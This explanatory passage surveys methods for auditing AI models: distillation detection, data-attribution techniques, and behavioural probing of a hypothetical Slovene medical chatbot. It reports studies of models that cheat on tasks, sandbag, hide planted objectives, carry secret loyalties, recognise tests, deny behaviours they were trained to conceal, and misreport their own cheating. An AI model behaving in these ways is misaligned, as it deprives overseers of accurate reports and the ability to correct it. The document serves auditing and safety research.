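Some of the training data may be the output of another model. The developer may have collected it on purpose, which is called distillation, or picked it up from the web. This matters to auditors partly because a model can take on another model's traits by training on its output, even when the text shows no sign of those traits.

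Informal signs of distillation are easy to spot. A model may introduce itself as ChatGPT or favour the same stock phrases as another company's model. But people post chatbot conversations and chatbot-written articles online, so a developer who only crawled the web will also have trained on chatbot text. To estimate an error rate for either sign, an auditor would need to know how often it appears in models trained without distillation, and outsiders have no reliable list of such models.

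Statistical tests compare outputs more carefully. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends the same random prompts to a suspected parent, a suspected child and several unrelated control models, then checks whether the parent and child agree more than the controls would suggest. However, this test is designed to detect models made by modifying the parent, not models trained from scratch on the parent's outputs. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) warns that tests based on similar outputs are "not always reliable".

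Error rates are much lower when the first model's owner marked its outputs in advance. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used a watermark that made a model slightly prefer certain words, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 40,000 of the marked texts. The owner's test flagged 79% to 81% of the new model's texts, depending on which model had produced the marked ones, compared with 1.3% to 1.4% for control models trained on unmarked output. Those rates are for single texts, so an owner who checks 100 texts from a model is very unlikely to confuse the two kinds of model.

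Auditors can detect even a small amount of another model's output in the training data. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) built a fingerprint into a model's answers to school maths problems and trained other models on 1,000 of its answers to various questions. The fingerprint appeared in 57 of 100 test answers when 50 of the 1,000 were maths answers, well above the detection threshold of 22, and never appeared when none were.

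As with watermarked datasets, both experiments cover only fine-tuning, and the owner has to mark the text beforehand, so an independent auditor can't run these tests alone. Even a clear positive result doesn't rule out an innocent explanation, since marked text can also reach a developer through the web.

### Checking the estimates against published figures

A developer could confirm or refute most of these estimates by publishing simple counts, provided that they were the right ones.

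| Estimate | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Language shares from a tokenizer | Shares by language, separately for the tokenizer's sample and the model's data |
| 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data concerns one actress | The share of Chinese pages that mention her, in both sets of data |
| An effective cutoff of 2019 for Wikipedia | The number of Wikipedia copies by date of version |
| Training on another model's outputs | The models that supplied text on purpose, and how much; for text from the web, the developer would have to estimate it too |

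A single cutoff date would not refute an estimate of an earlier effective cutoff, because RedPajama used a 2023 copy of Wikipedia and most of its Wikipedia text was still older. The EU's public summaries give sizes in broad bands, so they could expose a wildly wrong estimate but could not confirm that 39% of a sample was in languages other than English. Their fields for synthetic data could confirm deliberate use of another model's outputs. For the Slovene chatbot, the auditor would need the number of Slovene medical pages in the training data by the year they were written, not the year a crawler collected them.

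## Attribution: which data caused a behaviour

Attribution means estimating how much particular training data contributed to a particular output or behaviour. If the developer published the page counts and they showed that nine in ten Slovene medical pages dated from before 2022, that would settle the claim about the data's composition. But the raters, the dosing table or the missing filter might still have caused the wrong dose.

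### Retraining without the suspect data

The direct test is to retrain the model without the old pages and compare its answers with the original's. Chance in training also affects the answers, so the auditor has to train several models with the pages and several without, and compare the averages.

Such averages describe what the developer's training procedure tends to produce, but the health service wants to know about the one model its patients use. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) handles this by fixing every random choice in training, so that the same data always give the same model. Any change in the model after removing a text is then due to the removal.

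An auditor who doesn't know which texts to suspect needs a score for each one. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) describes a thorough method, which involves training many models on random subsets of the data and recording how each behaves. The method then fits a score to each text so that the sum of the scores in a subset predicts the behaviour of the model trained on it. Accurate scores may require tens or even hundreds of thousands of models, so most research tries to predict the result of retraining without doing it.

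### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training text counted slightly less, and extrapolates from there to leaving the text out. For a model trained on *n* texts,

change in *f* if text *z* is left out ≈ (1/*n*) × ∇*f* · *H*⁻¹ · ∇*L*(*z*)

Here *f* is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the old dose. The gradient ∇*L*(*z*) lists how fast the loss on *z* changes as each of the model's weights changes. The Hessian *H* describes how quickly the gradient of the loss over all the training data changes as the weights change, and multiplying ∇*L*(*z*) by its inverse gives how far the weights would move if *z* were removed. The gradient ∇*f* lists how fast *f* changes with each weight.

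Suppose a toy model has a single weight, θ, which is also its answer to how many tablets a day are safe. Three training pages give the old maximum of 8 and two give the new maximum of 4. Training minimises the average of (θ − dose)², so θ equals the mean dose, 6.4. For an old page, ∇*L* is 2 × (6.4 − 8) = −3.2, while *H* is 2 and ∇*f* is 1. The predicted change in the answer from removing one old page is therefore 1/5 × 1 × 1/2 × (−3.2) = −0.32. Retraining on the other four pages gives 6.0, an actual change of −0.40.

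| Pages left out | Predicted change | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| One old page | −0.32 | −0.40 |
| One new page | +0.48 | +0.60 |
| All three old pages | −0.96 | −2.40 |

The estimate is reasonably accurate for one page but poor for all three, because it adds up the effects of single pages, and each old page matters more once the others are gone. It is therefore least reliable when an auditor attributes a behaviour to "the old pages" as a group.

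### Approximations and their scores

For a model with a billion weights, *H* has a billion times a billion entries, so nobody can compute its inverse. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, but Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train language models that far. The crudest remedy is to drop *H* and measure how similar the gradient of a training text is to the gradient of the answer. A method called K-FAC approximates *H* layer by layer. TRAK treats the trained model as if it were a much simpler one, for which a good formula exists, and compresses the gradients by random projection. It needs only a few trained models. On two classification tasks, Park and colleagues found it as accurate as fitting scores to retrained models and 100 to 1,000 times faster.

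To test such scores, researchers train perhaps 100 to 500 models on random subsets of the data and predict each model's output by adding up the scores of the texts in its subset. They then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and real outputs. This correlation, called the linear datamodeling score, is 1 for a perfect ranking and around 0 for random guessing.

Ilyas and Engstrom ran this test with a random 1% of the training data removed each time. The best earlier methods scored 0.25 on a small image classifier and did no better than guessing on Gemma 2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions. Their own method, MAGIC, scored 0.96 on the classifier and 0.97 on Gemma 2B. It works backwards through every step of the training run to compute the influence function exactly. According to Chen, Golubovic and colleagues in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026),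 explaining each answer this way takes about as much computation as training the model. They reduce the computation by measuring mixtures of answers, but have not tested this on anything larger than a language model of 92 million parameters.

| Method | Computing cost | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without one group of texts | At least one training run | Training data and procedure |
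| Scores fitted to retrained models | Up to hundreds of thousands of training runs | Training data and procedure |
| Influence functions with K-FAC | A gradient for every training text | Weights and training data |
| TRAK | The same, for a handful of models | Weights of each model and training data |
| MAGIC | About one training run per answer | Training data and a run that can be repeated exactly |

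An outside auditor of a closed model has none of the items in the last column. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, a 2025 study of weaker forms of access, found that current methods still fail when they can use only a model's outputs. The study assumed throughout that the training data were available.

Even a developer would struggle to score every training document. In *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), influence functions took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples. At that rate, the 3.2 billion documents behind the largest OLMo 2 model would take more than a century on the same hardware. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) covered models of up to 52 billion parameters, but these were smaller than the assistant whose answers it aimed to explain, and it leaves open how far its conclusions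 apply to that assistant. Because it covers only pretraining, it can suggest how a model learned to produce a response, but not why the finished assistant gave that response rather than another.

### Whether the scores find the right texts

Sindlinger and colleagues checked influence functions against causes they had confirmed by retraining. They trained one small model on a body of English text and another on the same text without any sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern. They then looked at which training sentences the influence functions ranked highest for the test items that only the first model got right.

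With the best method, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the pattern behind "There are few cars" (as opposed to "There are all cars"). For the pattern in "The boy hurt himself", the figure was 30%. For facts such as the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both the city and the country.

Some of the other sentences may well have helped. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, also teaches a model which pronoun goes with "boy". The retraining results for facts also suggest that models learn from less direct evidence. The researchers removed the sentences that named both halves of a fact and, for rarer names, those that named only one half. The model trained on mixed English text lost only 52 of the roughly 113 facts it had learned. The filter probably missed some sentences, and models can also guess from related facts. Deleting every page that states the old Slovene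 dose might likewise leave the dose in the model.

Finding the documents behind a behaviour is harder when many of them state the same fact. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents the model had learned each one from. When a single document stated a fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated it, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. The share found by EK-FAC, a close relative of K-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. The old dose, copied across pharmacy sites, is much closer to the 50-document case.

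Part of the trouble comes from the loss, whose gradient at a token contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. A model that has learned a fact well may give its key word a probability of 99%, which multiplies the gradient there by 0.01. That word then contributes almost nothing to the document's score, which depends mostly on the less predictable words around it. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only each document's highest-scoring tokens. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method and the dataset. On an older benchmark of real facts, removing the factor also improved predictions of what retraining would do.

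An ordinary keyword search did well in both studies when the question and the source shared distinctive words. An auditor who has the data could therefore reasonably start with one, but a match does not show that the source caused the behaviour.

### Matching text with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) is a public tool that searches the complete training data of the OLMo models, which is 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest. It finds the longest stretches of words in a model's answer that also occur verbatim in the data. It keeps those that are long and made of rare words, and shows up to ten matching documents for each. A search takes about 4.5 seconds because the index is sorted in advance, like a dictionary.

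Text matching can find documents that had no influence on an answer and miss documents that did. A sentence telling patients to ask their doctor may match thousands of leaflets, even though the model would have produced it without them. A model can also learn an outdated dose from a page whose wording its answer never repeats. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, a 2026 study of copied code, found that OLMoTrace often failed to find the source after someone had renamed the variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

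*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes between asking whether the model drew on a memorised text to answer and asking how much a text influenced the behaviour. Text matching can't settle even the first question, because it establishes only that the words overlap. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence that it is true. They add that any company could run the tool on its own training data. For the Slovene chatbot, the tool would find pages that state the old dose in the same words, but the auditor would still have to find out whether those pages influenced the chatbot's answer.

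### Reproducing the failure in an open model

An outside auditor can train an open model on the suspect data and see whether it fails in the same way. For the chatbot, the auditor could fine-tune one copy of an open model on archived Slovene pages that give the old dose and another on similar pages that give the new dose, then put the patients' questions to both copies.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Jan Betley and others (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, an effect called emergent misalignment (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after fine-tuning on secure code, or on insecure code presented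 as teaching material. It therefore depended on both the flaws and the context in which the model saw them.

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the experiment with bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They generated 6,000 questions per field, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Training on wrong answers in any field made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment on average than obvious ones. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with a list that began with robbing a bank. The researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding the model's own wrong answers instead of training it on answers written by others.

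How often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers to questions unrelated to its fine-tuning data varies with the model, the questions and the judge. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% for a model fine-tuned on medical data, 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sport.

These experiments show that narrow training data can cause broad misbehaviour, but an auditor cannot use them to determine what caused a particular closed model's behaviour. If a commercial chatbot started to recommend bank robbery, its developer might have trained it on insecure code, bad medical advice or bad car advice, or with badly designed rewards, all of which can lead to similar behaviour. In experiments where researchers plant a cause and ask auditors to find it, the researchers know the correct answer.

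The Slovene reproduction would have the same weakness. The open model would probably pick up the old dose from the old pages, but it would also pick it up from ratings based on an old reference book. The auditor also has to choose how much suspect data to use, and enough of it will teach a model almost anything. Wang and colleagues found that how misaligned a model became depended on the share of wrong answers in the data. With human-written text, they saw broad misalignment only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with. Fine-tuning a finished model on a few thousand pages is also quite different from mixing those pages into trillions of tokens of pretraining data.

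A reproduction is most useful for ruling out explanations. Suppose the auditor trains the open model on far more old pages than the developer could plausibly have collected. If the model still gives the new dose, the old pages are less likely to be the cause, at least for models of that kind.

### Attributing a behaviour to individual examples

Reproducing a failure also gives the auditor a model whose weights and fine-tuning data are available, so attribution methods can be used on it. Most of these methods explain a single answer, but a tendency to give harmful advice shows up in many answers. Kowal and colleagues therefore measure how much each training example influences a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil". Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining reduced the trait on all four datasets they tried. A faster approximation took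 57 seconds per 1,000 examples and, in many settings, did about as well as full influence functions.

The strongest evidence so far on attributing a behaviour to training data comes from Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice and tested it on 44 questions. More than 95% of its answers were acceptable before fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterwards. They collected ten answers to each question, had another model judge them, and computed which training examples pushed the model towards the worse answers and away from the better ones. Then they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each choice of what to remove.

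| Examples removed (20%) | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Chosen at random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Least harmful, according to a safety classifier | about 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, but some did much more damage than others, and the influence scores identified the more damaging ones better than the safety classifier did. In another test, Paulo and colleagues trained each model on a tenth of the data. Models trained on the most influential tenth had a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than those trained on a random tenth, and models trained on the least influential tenth had a rate about 20 points lower.

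The scores rank the examples well, but they don't isolate the cause of the misalignment, since removing the worst fifth of the examples left most of it in place. Paulo and colleagues also couldn't work out what made an example influential. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting examples by those qualities had a weaker effect than selecting them by influence.

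This is still fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked in pretraining data for the origin of internal features that make models misbehave. They used the features to search a million web documents from an open pretraining collection and found stories about villains and domination. These stories are a plausible origin, but finding them does not show that a model trained without them would behave well.

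### Borrowing scores from a substitute model

An auditor might obtain a developer's fine-tuning data, perhaps through a court, but not the model. The obvious option would then be to score the data using an open model. Paulo and colleagues tested this by choosing OLMo's training examples with scores computed on Qwen and Llama models. These scores usually had an effect in the right direction, but a smaller one than OLMo's own scores. On bad car advice, scores from different models mostly correlated at 0.3 to 0.6, and on career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85.

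Small substitute models do better on broad questions about the data mixture. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models of different sizes on each of ten datasets. They measured how well the models predicted various test texts. The results for a model with 57 million parameters were a good guide to those for a model with 760 million, and took 1/175 of the compute. Even smaller models were less reliable guides on two of the six sets of test texts. Developers can use this method to choose between data sources. An outsider would need to know what the sources were, and would have to assume that the result extends to a model perhaps a thousand times larger.

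Similar answers from two models are weak evidence that those answers have the same causes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with GPT and Gemini models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, deleting one sentence of the prompt at a time to see which sentences affected the answer. For a typical pair of an open and a closed model, one model's confidence in its answers explained 67% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deleting sentences in one model explained only 40% of the variation in those effects in the other. The experiment tested prompts, not training data, but if two models rely on different sentences of the same prompt, an auditor shouldn't assume that they learned the answer from the same pages. The study had to exclude Claude and GPT-5 because they return no log-probabilities.

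### Causes that nobody can read in the data

All of this assumes that an auditor who found the responsible texts would recognise them. Subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and others described in 2025, is a counterexample. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loves wolves, for example, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers, fine-tuned a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest, and asked the student for its favourite animal.

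Before this training, the student, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Afterwards it mentioned them in up to 50.4%, and in up to 97.9% in a variant with a different system prompt, although the training data contained only numbers. According to the summary of the original finding in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the trait passes from teacher to student only if they share a base model.

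The teacher's trait apparently shifts how often the teacher picks certain numbers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies, and 40% to 92% of the effect remained. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), a student that starts from the same weights can pick up the trait from this shift because it has the same internal links between traits and numbers, whereas a different model would have different links.

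Models can also learn more consequential habits this way than a fondness for wolves. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student model trained on number lists learned to switch to French after a woman's name, even though the lists contained neither names nor French.

Nief and colleagues regard subliminal learning as fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a common low-compute method of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. Subliminal learning is therefore an unlikely explanation for something a model picked up in pretraining. The risk is greater when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of itself, as they might to avoid paying human writers.

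In such a case, reading the data would not help. Neither a keyword search for wolves nor OLMoTrace would find anything. Influence functions don't depend on readable content, so they might give some of the lists a high score, but the auditor would see nothing suspicious in the numbers. A record of which model wrote the numbers, and under what instructions, would be more useful than the numbers themselves.

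## Behavioural probing: from a failure to its possible causes

Behavioural probing means inferring a model's properties from its answers to designed prompts. It requires neither the weights nor the training data, so anyone who can use a closed model can try it. The auditor starts from a failure, finds out when it occurs and works back towards possible causes.

### From one bad answer to a pattern

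A single wrong answer may be a fluke, because models usually pick their words partly at random. The auditor of the Slovene chatbot should therefore ask about the dose many times, in fresh conversations, and count how often the old figure comes back. The wording should vary too, since 200 copies of one sentence would only measure the response to that sentence. If a share *p* of *n* answers gives the old dose, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly

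*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The auditor then changes one feature of the prompt at a time and keeps everything else the same. In this invented example, each row is based on 200 answers:

| Prompt | Answers with an outdated dose |
|---|---|
| Patient asks in Slovene | 82% ± 5 |
| Language: the same question in English | 2% ± 2 |
| Topic: another drug whose limit fell in 2022 | 75% ± 6 |
| Date: the patient asks for the limit "as of 2026" | 79% ± 6 |
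| Persona: a pharmacist asks | 60% ± 7 |

Language clearly matters, but the date probably doesn't, since a three-point gap could easily be chance. The pharmacist's lower rate is real but hard to interpret. Slovene text for professionals may be more up to date than text for patients, or the people who rated the answers may have taken more care over professional questions.

This procedure can identify a cause within the prompt. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents copy a teammate's cheating, and some of its experiments changed only the label on the teammate's work. Most agents copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and nearly all copied one labelled as accepted. Because nothing else changed, the label must have caused the difference. Vaid also registered all 17 experiments in advance, which guards against picking out chance results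 from many tests. But the experiments don't show what in the models' training made them so ready to copy.

Small samples can also mislead auditors. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts: a plain one, one with an instruction to solve the task legitimately, and one with a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. The share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% under the plain prompt to 8.5% under the strictest. With about 500 runs per prompt, that drop is far too large to be chance. However, four models seemed to cheat more when told not to. The 1,518 runs average 23 per model and prompt, so one more run with cheating raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points, and some of these increases may be noise.

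### Choosing the prompt that separates two explanations

Take two of the five explanations for the wrong dose: the old Slovene pages in the pretraining data and the outdated dosing table for Slovene speakers in the system prompt. Both predict the old dose when a patient asks in Slovene, so asking that question another thousand times would be a waste. The auditor needs a prompt for which the two explanations predict very different rates. The auditor's guesses might be:

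| Prompt | Old dose expected if old pages are the cause | Old dose expected if the table is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Question in Slovene | 80% | 80% |
| Question in Croatian, a related language | 40% | 10% |
| Question in English from a patient who mentions speaking Slovene | 10% | 70% |

The English question separates them best. Suppose the auditor asks it in five different wordings and gets the old dose once. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is

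(0.10 / 0.70) × (0.90 / 0.30)⁴ ≈ 12

in favour of the old pages. If the auditor had considered the two equally likely, and was sure that one of them was right, the probability of the old pages would rise from 50% to 92%.

The result depends heavily on the guess of 70%. The auditor hasn't seen the system prompt and has assumed that mentioning Slovene is enough for the table to apply. If the table applies only to messages written in Slovene, both explanations predict 10% for the English question, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the five answers don't favour either explanation.

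The auditor may also be wrong that the cause is one of these two. Raters who worked from an old reference book in post-training would produce the same pattern as old pages, with the old dose in Slovene and the new one in English. Suitable prompts can make some of the other explanations less likely:

| Explanation | Prompt that could expose it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| One badly translated warning | Slovene question about another drug | Old dose there too, so less likely |
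| Dosing table in the system prompt | English question from a Slovene speaker | Mostly the new dose, so less likely |
| Filter missing for Slovene | English question about the weekly total, which a filter might not recognise | New dose, so less likely |
| Old web pages | None found | Still possible |
| Raters with an old reference book | None found | Still possible |

The auditor has narrowed five explanations to two. Asking the chatbot to write a leaflet in Slovene may not separate them, even if the raters judged only answers to patients' questions, because rewards for one kind of answer often affect others. A leaflet with the old dose would therefore fit both explanations. If two explanations predict the same rate for every prompt the auditor can think of, collecting more answers won't separate them.

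### The same behaviour from different training

Researchers have produced the same behaviour with different training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained some copies on conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents that described it, written as reports on fictional tests of the model. Both methods produced all 14 behaviours. The experiments on emergent misalignment also suggest that different training data can lead to the same behaviour.

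Published safety tests therefore measure many failures without explaining them. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to report how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

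| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal reports that Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario five times, which makes at least 125 runs per model. Chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 8.0% and 62.8%. Both models come from Google, so a tendency shared by all the company's models can't explain it either. The two models may differ in size, in pretraining data, in what their rewards encouraged, or in several of these at once, and an outsider can't vary any of them separately. The scores are useful to a customer choosing an agent, but an auditor can't determine from them why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats.

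### Models that change during the audit

Comparing answers from different weeks makes sense only if the model stayed the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. Log-probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared averages over successive 24-hour periods and flagged only large jumps.

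They found 37 suspected changes at 7 of the 10 providers, an average of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a three-month audit would have about a one in five chance of spanning a change. The risk seems to be lower for closed models, since all but three of the changes affected open-weight models and none were seen at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details.

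The method costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, and in laboratory tests it detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. But it requires log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the OpenRouter marketplace returned them. It also can't distinguish a change in the model's weights from a change in the system prompt or hardware.

A provider might also send only some requests to a different model. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects this from text alone by checking whether a batch of answers contains too many that the advertised model would have been unlikely to write. When one request in ten went to a different model, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. Its false alarm rate on honest endpoints never exceeded 6.9%. But the auditor has to run the advertised model to calculate how unlikely an answer is,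 and the experiments used Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights are public. For a closed model, the best an auditor can do is mix the original prompts with the new ones throughout the audit. If the share of answers to the original Slovene question that give the old dose drops from 82% to 40% halfway through, the auditor should not compare answers from before and after the drop.

### Models that recognise a test

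A model may also behave differently because it detects that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model saw 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and answered up to five yes-or-no questions about where each record came from. A record's score was the share of the model's answers that pointed to a test. The AUC of this score ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models, newer ones did better than older ones from the same developer.

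This measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the model may not consider the possibility otherwise. Still, Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the internal signals associated with test awareness. Careful probing may be especially easy to recognise, because real patients don't send 200 versions of the same question. Auditors can start from real patients' messages, but changing one feature at a time makes even those look artificial.

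### What models report about themselves

Asking the chatbot why it gives the old dose is not very useful because a model has no reliable record of its own training, as gpt-oss-120b's wrong answer about its cutoff date showed.

Developers can also train a model not to admit to a behaviour. Before such training, the AuditBench models taught with documents admitted to their hidden behaviour in about 51% of tests, and those taught with conversations did so in about 9%. An auditor could have used that difference as a clue to the kind of data that produced a behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained the models not to admit to the behaviours, and the rates fell to about 2% and 1%, although the behaviours remained.

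Models can be unreliable even when describing what they have just done. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran cybersecurity tests and counted any action outside the permitted scope as cheating. It used another model to check the full record of each run, including the reasoning, and treated the cheating rates as minimum estimates because this monitor could miss cases. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five models cheated, and when asked about it afterwards, they said it was wrong less than half the time. An auditor with text-only access usually has no such record to check a model's account against.

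### Searching for a planted cause

Researchers test how well auditing works by planting something in a model and asking others to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and keep it secret. The goal was a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the task intends. Sheshadri and colleagues report that four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal, and three found it.

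Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, inspect its internal activity and search its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it stuck to its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting internal activity were key to success, and an outside auditor of a closed model can do neither. The success rates may somewhat overstate the agent's ability, since Anthropic had also used this challenge to develop it.

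Two other Anthropic agents had narrower jobs and did better. One received a description of a behaviour and wrote a test for it, and 88% of its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

AuditBench can be used to compare tools on 56 models, which cover the 14 behaviours. Each behaviour was taught in two ways, and each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and usually had one further tool. It submitted ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations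 for each combination of model and tools.

| Tool added to chat | Access it requires | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | Chat | 30.9% |
| Second model writes the openings of answers for the model to continue | Control over how an answer begins | 51.6% |
| Second model sets up prompts that make the model write the user's messages | Raw prompts without the chat format | 53.2% |
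| Second model writes plain text for the model to continue | Raw prompts without the chat format | 58.0% |
| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | Weights | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the weights, but they do require more than an ordinary chat window. For an outsider limited to chat, 35.5% is the more relevant figure. The second model's help also mattered, since the investigator did no better than with chat alone when it had to write its own openings or plain-text prompts.

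One of the successes shows how a model's outputs can reveal something about its training data. Some models praised every idea from an Anthropic researcher but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary chat. When it made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, because such users had appeared in their training data. The investigator followed this clue and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it.

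Access to the weights helped only with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For those models, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with the five tools that use the weights. On models with the stronger training, those tools lowered the rate by about four points. Sometimes the tools distracted the investigator, as when models under honesty steering confessed to faults they didn't have. In other cases the investigator saw the right clue but failed to interpret it. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

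Auditors' success depends heavily on how well a model hides the planted behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and wrongly accused neither of the two harmless ones. But those saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors had to work out which of five models were deliberately underperforming, and the people who built the models were trying to fool them. The auditors classified only one model correctly, and only two once they could train the models themselves. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a secret loyalty to a politician. Audits by query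 found nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, but a check of the training data flagged the examples responsible.

Fine-tuning access may help auditors when they cannot guess what triggers a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a small amount of further training on a fixed set of examples could expose hidden behaviours, even when the examples had little to do with them. However, its experiments took place in controlled settings, and outsiders are losing fine-tuning access to some closed models. OpenAI, for example, has withdrawn self-serve fine-tuning.

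To succeed in AuditBench, the investigator only had to name the behaviour, not work out whether the model had learned it from documents or from conversations. An auditor who already knows that the chatbot gives the old dose in Slovene has done the equivalent of that task, but still has to find the cause.

### The dispute over query access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read the answers. Queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because nobody can try every possible prompt. The auditor also can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the test prompts can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

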